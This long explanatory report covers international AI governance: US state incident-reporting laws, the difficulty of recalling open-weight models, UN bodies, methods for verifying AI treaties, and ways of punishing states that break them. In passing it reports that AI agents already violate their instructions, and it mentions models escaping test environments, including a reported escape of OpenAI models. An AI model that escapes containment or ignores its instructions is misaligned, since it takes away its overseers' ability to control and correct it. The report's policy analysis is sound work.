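California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. It also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, usually gives developers 72 hours to report rather than 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

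A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, compared with the EU's 3%. For the largest developers it is trivial. Publicity is probably the stronger incentive, since customers, journalists and plaintiffs can use it against a company if it breaks its own published plan.

### A downloaded model cannot be recalled

All these methods depend on someone still being able to switch the model off. Anthropic could disable Fable 5 within hours because it ran on servers the company controlled. But when a developer publishes an open-weight model, every user who downloads it has a complete copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards by training it further.

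In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the files on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but by then too many people had the files for Meta to remove them all.

Suppose the Commission concluded that a Chinese open-weight model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. It could ask the developer to withdraw the model and fine it for refusing. National authorities could press the platforms that host the files to delete them and cloud companies to stop offering the model. They could also act against European businesses that had built it into products. Each step would make the model harder to find and less useful commercially. But anyone who had already saved a copy could still use it, and police would have to catch them committing a crime. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of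 Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication only if governments apply them at the right points in the supply chain.

Italy has tried to enforce data protection rules against a foreign AI company. In January 2025 its data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but its open-weight models remained available to download, and Italians could run them without sending any data to China.

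The problem grows as open-weight models improve. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that these models were rapidly catching up with closed models in performance. If a regulator forces companies to block a dangerous ability in their closed models, an open-weight model may therefore soon offer the same ability without a reliable block.

A regulator has far more influence over an open model before its weights are published. An essay in Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks like everyone else. The AI Act already takes this approach with the most capable open models. It excuses many open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A fine after a bad release would come too late for that model. It could make the developer more careful with the next one, but it would have little effect on a developer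 that earned nothing in Europe.

Cutting off American open models would not solve the problem either. An essay in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will build on open models because they cannot afford to develop their own, so American limits would push them towards Chinese ones.

### Rules that other countries did not write

People outside Europe and the United States are affected by these laws but have no vote on them. A developer that changes its model to satisfy the Commission will often sell the changed version everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called this the "Brussels effect". It may protect a user in Nairobi, but only incidentally. Article 93 lets the Commission ask for safety measures when a model raises serious concern about a systemic risk "at Union level", so a danger confined to Kenya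 might not qualify.

Countries with small markets cannot easily do the same. If Kenya demanded the same tests and threatened the same fines, a developer might find it cheaper to leave than to comply. South Korea, a much larger market, has required some foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative since January 2026, but the maximum fine under its law is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

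Defenders of these laws can reply that the international alternatives have no penalties. A company can ignore the Hiroshima code without being fined, and the Council of Europe's convention is not in force. If the EU waited for a world body, developers would face fewer checks in the meantime, including on models that people in poorer countries use. The EU also claims less power than the objection implies, since it sets conditions for selling in its own market and a company can decline to sell there.

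That defence is much stronger for the AI Act than for the June export order. The Commission has to publish its rules, hear the company and defend its fines in court. The letter to Anthropic cut off users in every country without notice or a hearing, under a legal theory the department had previously rejected. The order may have been justified if officials knew of a danger they could not disclose. But foreign governments whose hospitals or banks depend on an American model now know that Washington can take it away without warning. That gives them a reason to prefer open-weight models, which no regulator can withdraw.

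## What can United Nations forums decide about AI, and whom do they bind?

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose a new legal duty about AI on every member state. It has not done so, and any of its five permanent members can veto such a duty. Other UN bodies make recommendations, give legal opinions or set standards for states that have agreed to follow them. No UN body regulates AI companies directly, so a UN rule binds a developer only once a government has put it into national law.

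### What each body can do

| Body | Strongest step it can take on AI | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Recommend rules, create a forum or adopt a treaty | No one, unless states join the treaty |
| Security Council | Order states to pass laws or impose sanctions | Every member state |
| International Court of Justice | Decide a dispute between states | The states in the case, if both accepted its jurisdiction |
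| Specialised agencies | Set standards for a field such as aviation | States that joined the agency's treaty, often with a right to opt out |
| Scientific Panel | Assess evidence | No one |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss policy and publish a summary | No one |

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. In March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, which called on governments to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. The resolution is not legally binding, though a government that keeps using such a system may violate a human rights treaty it has joined. The Assembly has more effect when it adopts a treaty that states can then join, such as the Hanoi Convention.

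The Security Council can give orders under Chapter VII of the UN Charter if it first determines that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from a permanent member (Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States). If a government sold a terrorist group an AI model for designing pathogens, the Council could declare the sale a threat to peace and forbid every country to supply that government with chips. A veto would probably block such an order if the seller were a permanent member or a close ally of one.

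The Council has debated AI several times since July 2023. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the companies that build AI systems must be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Council's attention but has no vote there.

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. If country A let a company release an untested model and criminals used it to shut down hospitals in country D, D could not sue the company in this court. It could argue that A failed to prevent serious harm abroad, but only if A had accepted the court's jurisdiction in a treaty or a general declaration. Just over 70 states have made such declarations, including only one permanent member of the Security Council, Britain. If D won and A ignored the judgment,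 D could turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua tried that in 1986 after winning a case against the United States, which vetoed the resolution.

The Assembly can also ask the court for an advisory opinion, which needs no state's consent but binds nobody. In July 2025 the court advised that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this includes regulating companies. A similar opinion on AI would give D's lawyers better arguments, though it would not force A into court.

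Specialised agencies come closest to routine international regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization issues safety standards under a 1944 treaty, and a country that cannot meet one must tell the others how its rules differ. The other countries can then refuse to recognise its safety certificates, which could keep its airlines out of their airports. This works because nearly every country has joined the treaty and wants its planes to land abroad. AI has no such treaty. The International Telecommunication Union's technical standards for AI are voluntary, as is the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted in 2021.

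### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and an annual forum, through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The resolution limits both to civilian AI, so neither can take up a government's military models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The United States and China have two members each.

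More than 2,600 people applied for the first Panel, whose term runs until February 2029. The Assembly approved the list of members by 117 votes to 2, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the US delegation called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Ukraine abstained because it feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest.

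The Panel synthesises existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs. Its work may inform policy but not prescribe it. The resolution gives it no right to demand a company's test results or enter a data centre, so it depends largely on what developers and outside researchers choose to share.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa presented the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July as the Panel's co-chairs. The Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and it found evidence that some already violate them. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models.

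The Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from statutes to company pledges, and judged them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. People who use these instruments rarely measure how well the instruments work. The Panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments can either act now on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may come too late.

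Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could still cite the Panel's findings to justify a testing rule, and a company would find them harder to dismiss than one government's opinion. The United Nations expects the Panel's first comprehensive report in 2027. The Panel also plans a brief on which governance instruments are effective.

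### Two days in Geneva

The annual forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The 193 nations Guterres mentioned in his opening speech are those entitled to attend. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, by the civil society project CADE, reported that more than 60 ministers and 1,000 outside organisations also took part.

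Resolution 79/325 called for participants in the Geneva meeting to discuss cooperation and share good practice, but did not call for negotiations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the organisers spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first. Most other groups put safety first.

Costa Rica's delegate made the most practical proposal in the safety session, calling for "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Countries would agree on terminology, comparable risk categories, standard documents, compatible incident reports and tests that work in several languages. Later they might recognise each other's audits and certificates. A developer could then show several regulators the same test results instead of paying for a new assessment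 in each country.

The Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a summary afterwards. It identifies four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page sets out:

- AI could greatly help development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop and govern AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
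- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to make existing initiatives more compatible.

Safety comes up here only as a general concern about risk and in relation to harm to children. None of the four areas mentions tests for frontier models, inspections or penalties.

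In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions urged the Dialogue's Co-Chairs to call for bans or moratoria on several uses of AI, including mass biometric surveillance and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They also wanted the Dialogue to prepare the ground for binding accountability standards. A stronger summary from the Co-Chairs would still have bound nobody, because they write it themselves and governments do not adopt it.

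The second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, could produce a firmer outcome. Its Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will not be binding either, but governments will have negotiated them and so will find them harder to disown.

The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments decided to set up both bodies. The Assembly will hold the review in its session opening in September 2027, and may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Participants in a policy discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the Dialogue currently has a mandate for only one more meeting.

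### A framework within a year

At the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to act faster and develop a multilateral framework within a year for managing AI risks. He wanted independent oversight, credible evaluations of powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

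The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He had already asked for both in his Geneva speech in July (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

The framework would not bind anyone. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy, said, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). He described it as something countries could use to build their own safety institutions.

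Guterres left most of the difficult choices to governments. In the invented case of the developer in country A that skipped its safety tests, governments would have to decide whether its model was powerful enough to need testing, who would test it and what should happen if it failed. They would also have to decide who must report an incident, to whom and how quickly. A duty to share incidents would help only if it bound developers as well as governments, since the EU reportedly learned of the OpenAI models' escape from a blog post.

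"Independent oversight" is just as open to interpretation. It could mean a committee that reads companies' reports, or inspectors with a right to enter laboratories. The committee would be much easier to agree on, but a developer could mislead it by leaving things out of its reports.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December (allAfrica, 2026), so he will not be there to settle these points. His successor could give AI a lower priority but could not abolish the Dialogue unilaterally, because the General Assembly created it (Chatham House, *Can the UN close the global AI gap?*, 2026). The one-year deadline would fall in November 2027, during the session in which the Assembly reviews the Compact, which would give governments a suitable occasion to adopt a framework if they want one.

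President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway made a separate appeal. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* gives its title as the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Gill said on 20 November that 32 states, about a sixth of the UN's members, had signed it, along with the European Commission. Like other pledges, it creates no legal duty.

A group of that size could write a treaty without waiting for the rest. In 1997 Norway hosted the talks that completed such a treaty, a ban on anti-personnel landmines that more than 160 states eventually joined. China, Russia and the United States never joined, and Finland, a member since 2012, left in January 2026 because of the threat from Russia. An AI treaty without China and the United States would leave out even more of what it was meant to regulate, because companies in those two countries develop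 almost all the leading general-purpose models.

### When the Security Council made law for everyone

The best precedent for a binding duty concerning AI is Security Council resolution 1540 of 2004. It requires every state to prohibit private people and groups from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also secure the materials for such weapons and control their export.

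The United States proposed the idea in September 2003. It became more urgent in February 2004, when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted to selling nuclear technology abroad. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for his network, and Malaysia had no comprehensive export-control law that could have stopped their export.

The five permanent members negotiated the draft for months before showing it to the ten elected members. Other countries could comment in an open debate on 22 April 2004, six days before the vote. India and others objected that 15 governments were making law for 191. Pakistan, then an elected member, had similar doubts but voted in favour, and the resolution passed unanimously. The permanent members gave up little, because the resolution does not affect their own arsenals.

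A committee of all the Council's members monitors how countries carry out the resolution, with help from a small group of experts. Each country had six months to report on its laws. The experts use a long checklist to compare each country's laws with the resolution's requirements, and they visit only if a government invites them. The committee puts countries that need legal or technical help in touch with donors, but it cannot punish anyone.

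States were slow to comply. By April 2006, 18 months after the deadline, 129 of the UN's 191 members had sent a report. By 2016, 176 of 193 had done so, and most of the others were poor countries. A report shows only that a government replied, and in 2016 the Council asked states to give more attention to enforcement, financing and export controls. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a state merely for lacking the required laws.

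Still, the resolution led to some changes in law that a recommendation might not have. Malaysia passed a broad export-control act in 2010, partly to comply. That was six years after the resolution, which would be a very long delay in a field that changes as quickly as AI.

Part of resolution 1540 may already cover AI. It requires countries to outlaw helping someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Training a model to guide terrorists through making a nerve agent should therefore be a crime in every country that has complied. The resolution also requires export controls on weapons-related technology that is on a country's own control list, so a government that listed such a model would arguably have to control the model's export.

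The Council could make this explicit by ordering all states to punish anyone who knowingly supplies an AI model for making weapons of mass destruction. No permanent member defends that conduct, so they could probably accept this duty more easily than any other on AI. It would also help with dual criminality, because countries would have matching offences.

A Security Council resolution requiring safety tests for frontier models would be much harder to pass and apply than the 2004 resolution, which could build on treaties that already defined and banned chemical and biological weapons. No treaty defines a dangerous AI model. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, whereas private citizens have no lawful use for a nerve agent. The duty to test would fall mainly on large companies doing legal business, and the two countries where most of them are based both have a veto.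 Customs officers also cannot stop someone from downloading an open-weight model the way they can intercept a centrifuge.

Compliance would probably be worse as well. A country can ban private nerve agents without employing many chemists, but to apply a testing law it needs people who can evaluate a frontier model, and the Scientific Panel found that most countries do not have them. India's objection would apply again, since most governments would have no vote on a law they had to pass.

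### Should agreement on terms come before binding rules?

Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that AI governance no longer lacks discussion. Researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, they write, and the UN has no authority to turn the talks into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need debate from well-documented harms, and to set clear expectations based on those harms, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

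That argument is convincing for child sexual abuse images. Britain and the EU have legislated against systems that generate them, and other governments can do the same without a UN report. Guterres said at the launch of the Panel's report that "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026).

It is weaker for frontier models, because governments have not agreed on what a rule should measure. Suppose a regulator in Kenya asks one in France for all the serious incidents involving a certain model. If France counts only incidents that injured someone, its list will leave out a case where the model escaped from a test environment but hurt nobody. Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an incident for this reason. A regulator cannot enforce a duty to report incidents without definitions and report forms.

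The Dialogue is reasonably well suited to this kind of work. Chatham House regards shared terms and compatible incident reports as technical rather than openly political measures that countries can agree on even when relations are tense, but acknowledges that the process cannot bind the United States or China. A year earlier, in *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), it called the new UN bodies "mostly powerless" but able to set important agendas.

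Earlier treaties show that a weak first agreement can lead to a strong one, though it often does not. In March 1985 governments adopted a convention on the ozone layer that promised research and cooperation but set no limits on the chemicals destroying it. Thirty months later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to make binding cuts and to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The climate convention of 1992 also began with shared science and general promises, but global carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

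Much of the difference comes from the industries involved. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could earn money from substitutes. Fossil fuels were far more important to the world economy and much harder to replace. Only a few companies make frontier AI, as in the ozone case, but they have no safer substitute ready to sell, and their governments see the technology as a source of power.

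Governments therefore have good reason to agree on terms first, but not to wait for complete evidence, which the Panel warns may come too late. They could start with a duty to report serious incidents, which would require less agreement about the risks than a limit on development and would supply some of the missing evidence. They could use the consultations around the New York meeting in May 2027 to define a serious incident. If the consultations produce only another list of broad themes, Aneja and Gupta's criticism will be much harder to answer.

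## How could a state's breach of an AI agreement be detected and punished?

Other governments could probably detect a breach that needed a very large data centre, because satellites can photograph such sites and only a few companies make the chips inside them. A breach that needed few chips or none, such as secretly sharing a trained model, would be much harder to detect. Punishing a state is harder still. No agreement that limits AI development is in force, and penalties for breaking comparable treaties have been limited to what powerful governments were willing to impose.

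### What inspectors could check

A promise to develop AI responsibly would be almost impossible to verify. A promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁵ operations unless it passes outside safety tests would give inspectors something to measure. They could check:

- how many specialised AI chips a country has, and whether new ones go where the seller said they would
- where the large data centres are and who runs them
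- how much compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models) went into each training run
- whether developers ran the required safety tests on the right model and reported the results honestly

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that they overlap heavily. Seven include inspectors at data centres, seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include satellite images.

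New chips are the easiest thing to count. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies supply the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. An inspectorate could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to locate. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But it had identified the data centres for only 15% of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace the owners of most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

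Satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of their theoretical speed, those chips would take about a month to train a model using 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's strictest duties begin. Satellites could therefore find sites where a state could train such a model in about a month or less. They are much less reliable for smaller sites, and the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study.

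Better algorithms will make the inspectors' job harder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a state could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today using about 4 × 10²³ operations in three years, 27 times fewer. An agreement would have to keep lowering its compute limit, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites.

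Inspectors might be able to confirm that a developer ran a safety test and that the model passed, but a pass does not prove that the model is safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a model as safe.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. Each layer could detect a breach that the others missed.

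| Layer | What it could reveal | Cost in secrecy | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What work each chip did | A flaw could expose models and data | Some features are common, but verification needs better designs and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Whether the data matches the work the operator declared | The tap handles code and model data, so both sides must trust it | Engineers still have to develop and test it |
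| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | A meter reveals little, but checkers must also rerun some of the work | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites, false declarations or skipped tests | Low if the channel is narrow and confidential | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Staff might give away trade or military secrets | Could start soon |
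| National intelligence | Any of these breaches, including undeclared sites | The inspected state cannot control what others learn | Already in use |

Suppose country A joins such an agreement and declares that one of its data centres spent March answering customers' questions. Power readings suggest that the chips did about 10²⁵ operations that month, but the declared work accounts for only 6 × 10²⁴. Inspectors would ask what the other 40% of the operations were for. Network taps could help them find out, because with current methods chips exchange much more data when they train a model than when they run one. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust and compare the results.

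Governments could not yet rely on the chip features, taps and sensors. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them until engineers make substantial progress. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend mainly on people, including inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

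Human sources have exposed treaty violations before. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, but secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Wasil and colleagues recount how defectors exposed it, beginning with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. The treaty had been in force for 14 years by then, and a similar delay would make an AI agreement useless.

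States and companies will resist some checks because they fear losing secrets. The United States rejected a proposed way to verify the biological weapons ban partly because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI developers have similar worries about their models' trained parameters. A tap or sensor could reduce the risk by reporting only whether the work matched the declaration.

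Verification can also threaten individuals. Scher and colleagues would have officials interview AI researchers and track where they work, and a repressive government could use those records to pressure its critics. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification tools could be used for harm. Baker and colleagues would limit checks to very large projects and require several parties to approve any enforcement action carried out by the equipment itself, such as switching off chips.

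### Four ways of punishing states

Detecting a breach is only useful if someone responds to it. Existing international bodies have tried very different responses.

| Regime | Who detects a breach | Who decides | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and UN Security Council | IAEA inspectors, often with help from national intelligence | The IAEA's board rules on compliance, and the Council decides on sanctions | UN sanctions, unless a permanent member vetoes them |
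| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Its own inspectors and investigators | Member states, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot agree | Loss of rights in the organisation, and possible referral to the UN |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Experts from other governments | Members, by consensus | Extra checks by foreign banks and less investment |
| Montreal Protocol | National reports and scientists who sample the air | Member states | For non-members, loss of trade in ozone-destroying chemicals and some products |

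**Iran and the IAEA.** An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and IAEA inspectors then found that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed several rounds of sanctions. The sanctions helped produce a 2015 deal in which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted more inspections. The United States left the deal in 2018 even though the IAEA had found that Iran was complying, and Iran later began to exceed the limits.

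In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and later let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 and voted 23 to 3 in September to report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Iran's ambassador argued that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible".

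UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025, but the committee meant to oversee them was not working (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Russia and China opposed reviving it (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). In October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*). On 19 November, inspectors were still waiting to return to the bombed nuclear sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

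An AI inspectorate could have the same right to inspect and power to report violations as the IAEA. The Security Council would be less useful for punishing violations, because the United States and China could each veto sanctions against themselves.

**Syria and the OPCW.** Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. Chemical attacks continued. Russia vetoed an extension of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, so the OPCW's members voted the next year to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. A year later, members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

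The suspension did not persuade Bashar al-Assad's government to disclose the rest of its programme. Inspectors got much better cooperation only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. An AI agreement could usefully adopt the OPCW's voting rule, which prevents any single state from blocking a finding against itself or an ally, but it would need a harsher penalty than the loss of a vote.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no treaty and cannot fine a country, but it publishes a "grey list" of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses and a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks then treat business with those countries as riskier. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by 7.6% of its GDP on average.

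In June 2018, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) put Pakistan on its grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering and terrorist financing. Pakistan worked through 34 required actions, changed its laws and prosecuted leaders of banned militant groups, and the FATF removed it in October 2022. Governments could create a similar list of countries that fail to supervise their AI developers. Cloud providers and chip sellers might then ask customers there for proof of safety tests. But a list puts much less pressure on a country that others depend on, and many countries depend on American or Chinese AI companies. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put Russia on its grey or black list that year, despite Ukraine's requests.

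The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later barred members from buying those countries' refrigerators and car air conditioners if they contained the chemicals. South Korea, which exported such products, joined in 1992, by most accounts largely because of the trade limits. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

Members of an AI agreement could likewise sell advanced chips only to one another. Unlike the American export controls on China, such a rule would let any country regain access by accepting the same duties as everyone else. Countries that stayed out might still see it as a blockade. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, describes some existing technology controls that way.

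Trade limits on outsiders do not stop members from cheating. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level. The scientists could find the source without China's help because the gas had spread through the atmosphere. Training a model releases nothing that foreign scientists could sample, so an AI agreement would depend more on inspections.

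### What proposed treaties would do

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty in which national AI safety institutes would assess the risk from AI models. If the institutes found the risk from a model unacceptable, "states parties should ensure its development is paused". Inspectors, perhaps from an international body, would check that governments were carrying out the treaty, but the states would "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions".

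If the institutes judged a company's model too dangerous, the government of the company's country would have to order the company to stop. The proposal sets no penalty for a government that refused. Governments might accept such a treaty more easily because it leaves enforcement to them. It would work well against a careless company whose government wanted to comply, but it would do little about a government that wanted the model for itself.

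Scholefield and colleagues also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others that would make refusal more expensive. An International AI Organization would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to "enforce restrictions on trading AI products with uncertified states". If A lost its certificate, its companies would lose customers in every certified country. This penalty would not depend on the Security Council, but A's trading partners would have to accept losses too. That would be hard if their hospitals and banks used A's models.

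The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, is by far the strictest. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-equivalent chips. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would take about five years to reach the training limit. An Executive Council, consisting at first of the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

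A member suspected of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could order a "challenge inspection", and the country would have to open the site within 24 hours. The chemical weapons treaty allows members to demand similar inspections, but none did so in its first 25 years, partly because accusing another state has political consequences. If the Council found a violation, it could make the country give up AI hardware or "call for sanctions".

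Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection "requires approval by consensus of the Executive Council", so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. The proposal partly addresses this by letting both countries run independent verification and see all the information the treaty body collects. China could then discover an American violation even if the United States vetoed a formal finding, but it would have to decide on its own how to respond.

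As a last resort, the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including "cyber operations to sabotage AI development" and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware". They would have to be necessary, proportionate and limited to stopping the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable of destroying humanity. A country that left the treaty would have to give up its large groups of chips and could still face such an attack.

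The legal basis for using force is doubtful. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Scher and colleagues argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act earlier. But the Charter prevails over other treaties, so an agreement between members could not make an unlawful attack lawful.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for protective actions. The strikes damaged nuclear sites, but they also led Iran to stop cooperating with the inspectors who could check what remained. An attack on a data centre could end inspections in the same way, and the attacked state would probably still have its engineers and copies of its models.

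States might also deter one another without a treaty, by threatening to sabotage any project that could give a rival a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that this could slow development but would be stable only if governments could see one another's projects clearly and companies' security were strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in foreign spies. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high. Verification under a treaty would give governments the same information without requiring weak security.

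### When breaking an agreement pays

Let G be what a breach is worth to a state, p the chance that others detect it, and L the loss they would then impose. The state's expected loss is p × L, so it comes out ahead on average if G is greater than p × L. This assumes that the state keeps all of G even if it is caught.

Suppose country A could gain $20 billion by secretly training a banned model and would lose $50 billion in trade if others found out. The amounts are invented, but they show how the answer changes:

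| Situation | Gain (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak inspection | $20 billion | 25% | $50 billion | $12.5 billion | Yes |
| Better inspection | $20 billion | 60% | $50 billion | $30 billion | No |
| Larger penalty | $20 billion | 25% | $100 billion | $25 billion | No |
| Lasting lead | $60 billion | 60% | $50 billion | $30 billion | Yes |
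| Lasting lead, certain detection | $60 billion | 100% | $50 billion | $50 billion | Yes |

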